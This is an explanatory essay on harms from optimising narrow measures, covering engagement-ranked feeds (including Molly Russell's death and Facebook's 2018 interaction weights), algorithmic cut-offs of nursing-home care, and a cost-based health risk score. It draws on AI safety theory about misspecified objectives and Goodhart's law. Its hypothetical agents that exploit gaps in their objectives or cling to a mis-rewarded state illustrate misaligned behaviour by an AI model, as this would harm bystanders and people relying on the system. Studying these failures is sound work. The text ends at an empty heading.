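# Side effects of optimising a narrow objective: engagement-ranked feeds, early cut-offs of medical care, and what they share

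## Optimised objectives and the people they leave out

Many automated systems are built to raise or lower one measurable quantity. A social media feed ranks posts by how likely a user is to click on them. An insurer pays for nursing care until about the day a computer model predicts the patient will be ready to go home. Such a system can succeed by its own measure and still hurt people, because the measure omits something they need. Researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, call this harm a negative side effect. Economists have an older term, externality, for a cost that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it.

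Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from Harrow in London, died by suicide in November 2017. She had started using Instagram in 2016, about the time it introduced an algorithm to rank what users saw. Observer's *Social Media Contributed to the Death of a 14-Year-Old Girl* (2022) reports data from Meta, Instagram's owner, showing that in her last six months she interacted with 2,100 posts about suicide, self-harm and depression, roughly twelve a day. The coroner at her inquest, Andrew Walker, said that the platforms' algorithms had led to "binge periods" of images, video and text, some of which she had never requested. He concluded that online material had harmed her when she was already ill with depression and had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". Both quotations are from *Molly Russell's family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022), a statement by the family's solicitors,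 Leigh Day. A summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory gives the same account of the algorithms' role. Meta's head of health and wellbeing apologised for posts that broke Instagram's rules but told the inquest that most of what Molly saw was safe. Pinterest's head of community operations conceded that his site had not been safe when she used it.

Frances Walter was 85 and lived alone in Wisconsin when she shattered her left shoulder. She had Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance programme for older people. An algorithm from the care-management company NaviHealth estimated that she could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. On the 17th day, in June 2019, her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying. According to her medical notes from that month, her pain was at the top of the scale and she could not dress herself or push a walker without help.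 Ross and Herman (2023), investigating the case for the health news outlet STAT, found that a NaviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6 days shortly before the denial. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that Walter was owed for more than three weeks of treatment. NaviHealth says the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and plays no part in coverage decisions. Security Health Plan declined to discuss her case, citing privacy law.

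One such match could be chance, but KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* describes another. Ken Drost, 87, was a member of the same plan, and his insurer moved to end his cover after 16 days, the number NaviHealth had predicted. Disputed cases that reach reporters cannot show how often the insurer's end date matches the predicted one.

### What the terms mean

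An *objective* is the quantity that a system, or the organisation running it, works to raise or lower. For a feed this is usually engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, comments and shares. Few people value a click for its own sake. It is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what is wanted. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that a system that learns from behaviour learns mostly about quick emotional reactions, because these are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgments.

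The nursing-home prediction also relies on a proxy, using how long earlier patients stayed to estimate how long this patient needs to stay. But some patients leave because their money runs out, and others stay because nobody at home can help them. "Length of stay is not some biological variable," Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman.

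A *side effect* is a change that results from pursuing an objective but is not counted in it. An *externality* is a harm that falls on people other than those who decide and profit. The two overlap but are not the same. If a cleaning robot breaks its owner's vase while following her instructions, that is a side effect but not an externality, because only she is harmed. If a factory's owners measure its smoke exactly and still vent it over a town, they knowingly impose an externality.

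*Specification failure* is harm that a system causes while competently pursuing its stated objective, because that objective differs from what people wanted or should have wanted. The system's competence distinguishes this from harm caused by bad prediction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives a test, which is that a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A feed that predicted without error what a depressed 14-year-old would open next would serve her worse than a less accurate one, so its failure is one of specification. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) sets out the problem formally and uses the click-driven recommender as a real-world example.

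The same test gives a mixed result for Walter's case. A better model might have properly weighted her allergy to pain medicine and predicted a longer stay, so some of the harm looks like ordinary error. But even a perfect forecast of when patients like her usually leave would not establish that she could manage at home, so an insurer that treats the forecast as a finding about her has the wrong objective.

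Amodei and colleagues define an accident as a case in which a designer had one aim in mind and the system produced something harmful and unexpected. Deliberate misuse does not fit this definition, because the person responsible foresees the harm and goes ahead. Several former NaviHealth employees told Ross and Herman that they found the algorithm helpful but objected to how their managers applied it. If they are right, and if the managers knew what early discharges did to patients, calling the harm a "specification failure" would understate the managers' responsibility. UnitedHealth Group, which has owned NaviHealth since 2020, says it does not use the tool to deny care.

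Even well-intentioned designers find it hard to write an objective without gaps. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) warns that rules written case by case are usually incomplete, and that more capable systems will be better at finding the gaps.

### What does the optimising

People call quite different kinds of systems "reward-optimising", but most of the systems that have drawn complaints are not reward-optimising in the strict sense.

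The strict sense belongs to reinforcement learning. A program, called an agent, acts step by step, receives a number called a reward after each action, and learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes its expected total reward as large as possible. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give the standard expression for the value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$:

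$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, r_{t+k+1} \;\middle|\; s_t = s\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward at each step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Because the sum includes future rewards, an agent can learn to accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. Chatbots that companies train on users' approval come closest to this.

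A ranking system with fixed weights is simpler and doesn't need to plan ahead. A model predicts how likely a user is to click on a post, comment on it or keep watching. The company assigns a weight to each action, adds up the weighted predictions to score each post, and shows the highest-scoring posts first. The feed favours engagement because of this weighting and sorting, while training makes the predictions accurate. Molly Russell's Instagram feed was of this kind, going by the inquest's account of a content-ranking algorithm, although the coroner did not say what the ranking was meant to increase.

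For nursing-home stays, the organisation does the optimising. NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, only estimates how long a patient will stay, by comparing the patient with a database of six million earlier ones. According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, NaviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and in 2023 narrowed the target to less than 1%. The target applied to a manager's whole caseload, so if the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay a total of 101. A case manager could therefore keep one patient longer if others left early. UnitedHealth replies that medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria. A NaviHealth spokesperson described the target as one of several performance measures, which the company does not apply to any individual patient's care.

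Walter lost her cover in 2019, before UnitedHealth bought NaviHealth and before the documented targets. Her case shows a medical director relying on a prediction, but it is not evidence about the targets. The former staff who complained of pressure said that the pressure grew after the purchase.

A measured quantity steers the outcome in all of these systems, even those that don't optimise an objective in the strict sense. The distinction still matters for repairing them, because a repair has to address the source of the pressure. If an employee cuts off a nursing-home patient's care early because of pressure from an annual review, rewriting a reward function won't help the patient.

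### Who pays and who bears the cost

Instagram is free to use and makes money by selling its users' attention to advertisers, so time on the app brings in revenue whether or not users are later glad they spent it. Down To Earth's *Meta & Google just lost a landmark social media addiction case* reports that a young American woman known as K.G.M. accused Meta and YouTube of adding features such as endless scrolling to hook children and increase profits. A Los Angeles jury found both companies negligent, and both dispute the verdict. CBS News's *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* quotes Meta as saying that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". Google said that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site.

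Medicare Advantage creates similar incentives. The federal government pays the insurer a monthly sum for each member, regardless of how much care the member needs, so the insurer covers every nursing-home day with money it already has. According to KFF Health News, the health department's inspector general sees this as a potential incentive to deny care to increase profit.

So the payment that defines success comes from someone other than the user or patient. The companies still have reason to care about these people. Users can quit an app and members can change plans, and Tom Scully, who founded NaviHealth, told Ross and Herman that a company which wrongly denied care would damage its own reputation. The older way of paying did not put patients first either. For decades nursing homes earned more by keeping people longer, and they sometimes billed Medicare for care that patients did not need.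 Many patients want to go home, where the risk of infection is lower, so an insurer that cuts an unneeded week helps them. But the saving in the insurer's accounts is the same whether or not the patient needed the week.

Some of the people affected never dealt with the system at all. Holly Hennessy made about 100 phone calls after UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for the care of her mother, who had a broken leg, and the nursing-home bill approached $40,000 before a judge ruled that the insurer should cover it. Walter spent down her savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, which shifted part of the cost to taxpayers. Feeds also affect parents, who may have no idea what a child is seeing (Molly Russell's father said he had none), and schools, which teach the same teenagers the next morning but have no say in how the feeds are ranked.

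Adults who choose to open an app are arguably not bystanders. That argument is much weaker for a 14-year-old, or for a woman with a broken shoulder who chose her insurance long before she knew about an algorithm.

Raji and Dobbe (2024) take this argument furthest in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They argue that the reward that suits a system's deployer is sometimes inherently harmful to another group, and that the deployer may know it. Their example is Netflix, which released viewing records for a public contest to improve its recommendations and then faced a class action over privacy. US law protects video records unusually well, so subscribers had a legal means of defending their interests. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have been as willing to compromise without that law. They point to screen addiction among young people as a harm with fewer legal consequences and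 correspondingly little influence on corporate decisions.

### From a vase to a person

"Negative side effects" became a named research problem in AI safety in 2016, when Amodei and colleagues included it in a list of practical ways machine learning could go wrong. Their example was a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage the electrical sockets or the walls, and no list of penalties will cover everything. An objective that concerns only one part of the surroundings gives no weight to the rest, so the robot may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

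"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses penalising a robot for any change from the starting state, but such a robot would also resist changes made by other people. A better version compares the result with what would have happened had the robot done nothing. Doing nothing can still cause harm, though, as when a robot carrying a heavy box suddenly stops. Similarly, an insurer may cause harm if it stops paying halfway through a patient's recovery. A feed also has no neutral setting, since posts must appear in some order.

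"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) also says that systems that only output a recommendation typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm", compared with machines that control, for example, an industrial process. That now seems to understate the risk. A feed only makes suggestions, but they fill the screen unless the user looks for something else. nH Predict only produces an estimate, but the estimate becomes close to an order once staff must account for departing from it.

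Amodei and colleagues recognised that people were the real concern. They called side effects a stand-in for externalities: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." Yet *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) observes that much of the early work that followed focused on a single agent and its surroundings. Effects on human health may also take time to appear.

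Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues took the remark about externalities literally. When their agent finishes its task, in a state $s'$, its reward becomes

$$\alpha_1\, r_1 + \gamma\, \alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\, V(s')$$

where $r_1$ is the agent's own reward and each $V$ is one possible account of how good the final state is for others, weighted by its probability $P(V)$. The two numbers $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, which they call caring coefficients, set how much the agent's own reward and other people's prospects count. With $\alpha_2$ at zero the agent is oblivious to everyone else. A ranking score with no term for the reader's health is in that condition.

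Their formula still requires someone to estimate what is good for others, and an effect that helps one person may harm another. It also assumes that the other agents follow habits they acquired earlier and have stopped learning, whereas people keep learning. Lerman describes a loop in which people's behaviour becomes data that train an algorithm, the algorithm decides what they see, and what they see changes their behaviour. When a teenager lingers on a sad post, this reveals something about her mood that evening, but the system may treat it as a taste for such posts. Lerman accepts that researchers still dispute whether social media causes poor mental health. The loop explains how harm could build up but doesn't prove that it does.

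Something similar could happen with nursing-home stays. NaviHealth says its database includes the care of other Medicare Advantage members. If some of them went home early because an insurer stopped paying, their short stays would shorten the stays predicted for later patients. The company has declined to say in any detail where the data come from, so outsiders cannot check whether this has happened.

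## Why optimising one measure damages what it omits

The box-moving robot breaks the vase only because the vase stands where the boxes have to go. Most harm from narrow objectives similarly arises because what is measured and what is omitted compete for the same space, money or time. *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, bases a proof on this competition.

### The theorem

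In this model, a person asks a robot to improve a world that has $L$ attributes. The person's utility $U$ increases with each attribute. A constraint limits which combinations of attributes are possible, and each attribute has a minimum value. The person cannot write down everything she cares about, so she gives the robot a proxy that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes. The robot then raises the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

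If the process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a counted attribute, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

An omitted attribute's floor can be tolerable, so this result alone does not establish harm. The main theorem adds two conditions. First, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good must be compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, any change pushed far enough in one direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. For any level of utility, however bad, full optimisation then ends at or below that level if the floor is low enough. This holds whichever attributes are counted and whatever method of optimisation is used.

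Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the first condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of attribute $i$ as

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the amount of the attribute and $C$ is the constraint function. This is the utility gained for each unit of the shared resource that goes into the attribute. If it shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, trades that start as good bargains eventually turn bad.

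Their example is a feed whose designer values ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The feed starts out chronological or random, with plenty of diversity and wellbeing. Revenue is easy to measure and wellbeing extremely hard, so the designer puts only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. Utility climbs, levels off and then drops quickly. Choosing any other pair of attributes for the proxy also ends in a loss of utility. With resources spread evenly, each attribute is at 5 and utility is 20. If no attribute can go below zero, fully optimising the proxy leaves the two attributes in it at about 7.1 and the other two at zero, for a utility of about 14.1.

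### Ten units to share

In a simple example with two attributes, engagement $e$ and wellbeing $w$ share 10 units, so $w = 10 - e$. The true value is $\sqrt{e} + \sqrt{w}$, and the proxy is $\sqrt{e}$ alone.

| Engagement $e$ | Wellbeing $w$ | Proxy $\sqrt{e}$ | True value $\sqrt{e}+\sqrt{w}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.73 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
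| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Between $e=1$ and $e=5$ the proxy and the true value rise together. A company that tested its proxy in this range, by asking users how satisfied they were overall, would conclude that the proxy worked. Wellbeing falls from the first step, but people start with so much of it that the extra engagement benefits them more than the lost wellbeing harms them.

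The best place to stop is $e=5$, where a little more engagement adds exactly as much as the lost wellbeing takes away:

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{e}} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{w}}$$

The proxy rises all the way to 10, so nobody could find this point from the proxy alone. The first step past the peak, to $e=6$, lowers value by only 0.02, too little for most surveys to detect. The last step, from 9 to 10, lowers it by 0.84, nearly two thirds of the whole fall. At $e=9$ people are still no worse off than when they started, so an audit comparing the present with the starting point would pass the system just before the largest drop. If the feed had begun at 5, every increase in engagement would have done harm.

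Someone who could see the true value could change the proxy along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy that counts the attributes with the highest current sensitivity will increase the true value for a limited distance, provided the robot wastes nothing. The person then has to choose the attributes again, and the robot must move slowly enough to let her. In this example, the robot would raise engagement to 5 and stop.

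Because wellbeing cannot fall below zero in this example, the loss stops at about a fifth of the starting value. Utility can become "arbitrarily low", as in the theorem, only if an omitted attribute can keep getting worse.

### How well real cases fit

People want more from a feed or a nursing home than one number measures, and the things they want usually draw on the same limited resource. An hour on an app comes out of sleep, homework or time with friends, and a nursing-home day comes out of the insurer's fixed payment. But improving the measure has to make something else worse only when there is no slack left. Until then, engineers can improve a badly designed feed in ways that please both advertisers and readers.

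Real proxies are more affected by what they omit than the model's proxy is. A user who feels worse may delete the app, so wellbeing can affect engagement, perhaps months later. The theorem also describes the end point of optimisation that nobody interrupts, and no company optimises forever. Staff object, customers leave, executives change the formula, and a judge may order the insurer to pay, as happened in Frances Walter's case.

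In the model, the utility that falls is the designer's own. A company that places no value on community wellbeing loses no utility when that wellbeing declines. The harm to users is then an externality, which a proof about the designer's losses does not cover.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

A looser version of the idea dates from 1975, when the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that people often treat as one.

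Regressional failure is the mildest kind. The measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting high scorers selects for luck as well as ability. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. The players will be better than average, but not as good as you would expect from their height. If ability and noise vary equally, someone 20 points above average on the measure will typically be only 10 points above average on the goal.

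Extremal failure can be damaging. Suppose a firm finds that staff who work 42 hours a week get more done than staff who work 38. If it then promotes whoever works 90 hours, it will promote exhausted people, because the relationship held only for ordinary working weeks. The ten-unit example fails in the same way, because engagement is a good guide to value up to 5 and a bad one beyond it.

Causal failure happens when someone changes the measure without changing whatever made it informative. A teacher who alters pupils' marks does not improve their learning. A short stay in a nursing home often indicates quick recovery, but an insurer cannot make a patient recover faster by shortening her stay.

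Other people may also respond to the measure with aims of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form of this adversarial failure the cobra effect, after a reward for dead cobras in colonial India that supposedly led people to breed them. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) recounts a similar scheme in French-colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

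The mechanisms often occur together, but they need different remedies. For example, a statistician can correct for noise, but that correction would not have changed the rat catchers' behaviour.

### Paying for one task out of several

Economists had already studied the problem in people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the test covered. Some teachers cheated. One in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

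In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures with some noise, and higher-order thinking, which no test measures. The school pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of $\alpha$ for each unit of measured performance. If the teacher does some of both, the best bonus is

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the school's gains from a little more teaching of basic skills and of thinking skills, $r$ is the teacher's dislike of risk, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the test. The $C$ terms describe how the burden of effort on the teacher grows, and $C_{12}$ is positive when work on one task makes work on the other more burdensome. The bonus then draws effort away from thinking skills, and the numerator subtracts the loss. A more accurate test of basic skills doesn't remove this loss, so if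 it is large enough, the best bonus is zero even with a perfect test.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the same reasoning to home repairs. A homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not how much care he takes, and a job done with no care is worth nothing to her. In the model, any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads him to put all his attention into speed, so she does best to pay a flat fee. They suggest this is why home remodelling contracts rarely reward timely completion. Such rewards are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality.

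The flat fee works because people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, but software has no such baseline. If engineers reduce the weight on clicks in a ranking score and put nothing in its place, the order of posts becomes more arbitrary and no better for the reader.

NaviHealth's case managers are more like the teachers. Their employer can easily count days in a nursing home, but whether a patient will cope alone is harder to measure, so the theory predicts that a target for days would make case managers focus more on length of stay. If the target is only one of several measures, as the company says, the size of this effect would depend on how well the other measures captured the patients' condition.

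### Objectives as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. A seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 makes no provision for a hurricane that wipes out the crop. People may leave such gaps because they fail to imagine a case, decide that drafting a clause would cost too much, or know that no court could verify whether anyone had kept to it. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. Designers leave gaps in objectives for much the same reasons, and the paper calls misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

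Law and custom usually fill the gaps in a contract. A woman whom the owner pays by the box to clear a room will walk around a vase, even though her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows that the owner could charge her for breaking it, that her reputation would suffer and that she would feel ashamed. A robot with the same terms has only its stated reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore expect any robust solution to need some way for an AI system to consult outside norms, since writing all of those norms in beforehand is as impossible as writing a complete contract.

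They also discuss Facebook's news feed, where rewarding short-term clicks may damage engagement in the long run. Economists would consider "selling the firm to the agent", which here means giving the algorithm an objective that covers everything users, advertisers and hence Facebook care about. This would fill some gaps, but a teenager's interests would still count only as far as they affected the company's.

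### Predicting cost in place of need

Outsiders can rarely compare the proxy a commercial algorithm uses with the goal it stands for. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) made that comparison for software that US health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health organisations apply tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people a year. The extra help was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care.

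The researchers used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers then compared the scores with the patients' diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. If the score $R$ treated the two groups alike as a guide to health $H$, then

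$$E[H \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[H \mid R, \text{White}]$$

so that Black and White patients with equal scores would be equally ill on average.

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, 26.3% more than White patients, who had 3.8. Across the whole sample, Black patients averaged 1.9 conditions and White patients 1.2, yet their average scores were almost the same, at the 52nd and 50th percentiles.

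The explanation is that care for a Black patient cost about $1,800 a year less than care for a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The researchers suggested causes ranging from distrust of the health system to discrimination by its staff. Patients who cost the same could still differ in need. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* points out that more of the money for Black patients went on emergencies, such as complications of diabetes. In the hospital's records, Black patients made 0.35 emergency visits a year, compared with 0.19 for White patients, but fewer outpatient visits.

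To estimate the effect of removing the bias, the researchers used past records to simulate replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the threshold were equally healthy (the procedure is summarised in NIHCM's *Research Insights*). In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This can show who would have qualified, but not how much the help would have improved their health.

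This is a clear case of specification failure, because even a perfect forecast of cost would not have closed the gap. It is also simpler than the theorem's case, because sorting once by the wrong quantity was enough to cause the gap, without anyone driving costs to an extreme.

Optum, which sold the algorithm, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationally. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than White patients whom the algorithm ranked as equally in need. The figure comes from a news report quoted on the blog Ethical Psychology, which also says the researchers were working with Optum on a fix. They also offered other developers free help. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a question for reviewers about whether a model's target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs.

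Ordinary accuracy checks would have missed the problem, since the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents a method for comparing possible targets before anyone builds the full model. The method's developers compared total cost, avoidable cost and active chronic conditions using data from 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, and report that this was enough to identify the least biased target.

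When a model is trained to predict a proxy, giving it more data can make it worse at predicting what the proxy stands for. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows this with models that predict arrests as a stand-in for crime. Suppose two people have identical arrest records, but one lives in a heavily policed district, where it takes fewer offences to build up the same record. If people behave similarly across districts, that person has probably offended less. But police will still arrest residents of that district more often, so a model that knows the address will give the person a higher score. Adding the address therefore improves the model's predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of crime.

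### How close a proxy has to be

The theorem does not say how large the harm will be or how soon it will come, so it cannot tell a regulator how many hours on an app are too many. It also concerns proxies that leave something out entirely. Suppose the proxy in the ten-unit example becomes $\sqrt{e} + a\sqrt{w}$, with $a$ between 0 and 1. Full optimisation now stops at

$$e = \frac{10}{1+a^2}$$

With wellbeing at half its proper weight, $e$ is 8 and the true value is 4.24, compared with 4.00 at the start and a best possible 4.47. At a third of the proper weight, people end up exactly as well off as they began, and below a third they end up worse off. Mild optimisation is safer still, because even the crudest proxy raised the true value until $e$ reached 5.

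In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. When the gap has a long tail, optimising the measure heavily can harm the goal, which they call the strong form of Goodhart's law. In the weak form, further optimisation is useless but not harmful.

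A small error in a proxy reward can still be ruinous. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which an agent can earn a large reward $M$ by moving on from an intermediate state, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy wrongly gives a reward of $M/20$ for being in the intermediate state and is correct everywhere else, the agent maximises the proxy by staying there and never reaching the goal. Only an agent that plans over many steps can fail this way, so a system trained by reinforcement learning could, but a feed that sorts posts by fixed weights cannot.

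## How an engagement-ranked feed decides what to show

Users of Twitter, now X, write roughly 400 million posts a day but each read only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, so some kind of sorting is unavoidable. When a feed sorts posts by fixed weights, its effects depend mainly on which user actions the company counts and how heavily it counts them.

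### From 400 million posts to one screen

The platform first removes clearly illegal material and picks a set of candidates, such as recent posts from accounts the user follows. A model then predicts how the user will act on each candidate. In April 2023 Twitter's model predicted ten actions, including reposting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on a post for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*).

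For user $u$ and post $i$, the weighted sum of these predictions, or ranking score, is

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_{a} w_a\, P(a \mid u, i)$$

where $P(a \mid u,i)$ is the predicted probability that the user takes action $a$ on seeing the post, and $w_a$ is the weight the company gives that action.

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of commenting on it. For post B the chances are 4% and 3%.

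| Weight of a like | Weight of a comment | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 | 0.04 + 0.45 = 0.49 | B |
| 1 | 3 | 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 | Tie |
| 1 | 2 | 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 | 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10 | A |

The user, the posts and the predictions are the same in every row. Even if the predictions were perfect, the right order would still depend on how many likes a comment is worth. Someone at the company has to decide that, because more training data would not settle it. A comment that thanks the author also counts the same in the score as one that insults him, unless the company trains the model to tell them apart.

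Platforms usually adjust the sorted list before showing it, for instance to stop one account from filling the screen, and they insert advertisements. They then log what the user does and use the logs to train the next version of the model. The logs cover only the posts that appeared, and posts near the top attract attention partly because of their position.

The MusicLab experiment, which Lerman recounts, shows how much this can matter. Participants rated songs by unknown artists, which the researchers listed in order of earlier downloads. A few songs came to dominate, but which songs did varied widely between groups that started from identical conditions, and a song's quality was a poor guide to its popularity. Sorting by past downloads was enough to produce these results without personalised predictions.

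### The weights Facebook chose in 2018

Companies rarely publish the reasoning behind their weights. Facebook's became public in 2021 through internal documents, some of which came from the whistleblower Frances Haugen. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, Wall Street Journal, 2021) and *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz, CNN) cover the documents in detail.

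Through 2017 Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less and less, and staff feared that people might leave. In January 2018 the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's wellbeing than such interaction, and said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

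Staff had little more than a month to set the weights, according to Metz. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also predicted how many more posts people would write after receiving a few extra likes or comments, based on experiments that had added these to some posts. The weights therefore partly reflected what kept people posting, which may differ from what readers found worthwhile.

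| Interaction | Points at launch |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation (RSVP) | 15 in Metz's account, 30 in Hagey and Horwitz's |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the two people were, multiplying by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment from a stranger was worth nine points. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different words or similar units, so insults could qualify. Reshares earned 5 or 30 points, even though many people in the surveys had placed little value on having their posts reshared because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

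The change succeeded on the company's main measures. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but an internal note that Metz cites lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the measures that rose. Both could be true if people spent less time on other parts of the platform.

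After the change, many users said in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018 that the quality of their feeds had declined. An internal memo that November reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they drew more negative comments, and that the same pattern held across 13 other popular publishers and sites. Data scientists wrote of "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content", such as politics and news. They blamed the heavy weight given to reshares, among which misinformation and violent material were unusually common. Users did find posts from close connections more meaningful, but the staff who studied the change concluded that the harm from rewarding reshares and comments outweighed the benefits.

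Facebook took years to repair the formula. One part of it, "downstream MSI", raised a post's rank if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share it. Facebook reduced this boost for health and civic information in spring 2020, after tests showed that doing so limited false content. When staff proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test, but according to an internal memo the company would not launch the change if it substantially lowered MSI, the same measure that had caused the trouble. In August 2021 Facebook announced wider tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

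The "angry" emoji started at five points like the other reactions, fell to 1.5, and was due to fall to zero around October 2020. By then, emojis were worth between 0 and 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. A planning document shows that staff considered both 0 and 0.5 points for "angry" and asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public.

The "angry" emoji may have received more attention than it deserved. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often, so when the two had equal weight, "love" did far more to promote posts overall. But a site-wide average is weak evidence of which posts benefited. Nieman Lab (2021) cites an earlier report that "angry" was the dominant reaction on many pages. Angry readers could still write comments, and at launch a comment had counted six times as much as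 the emoji.

Facebook's spokesman said that partisan divisions in the United States were growing long before the company existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company employed a team to limit the damage.

### When behaviour misreports preference

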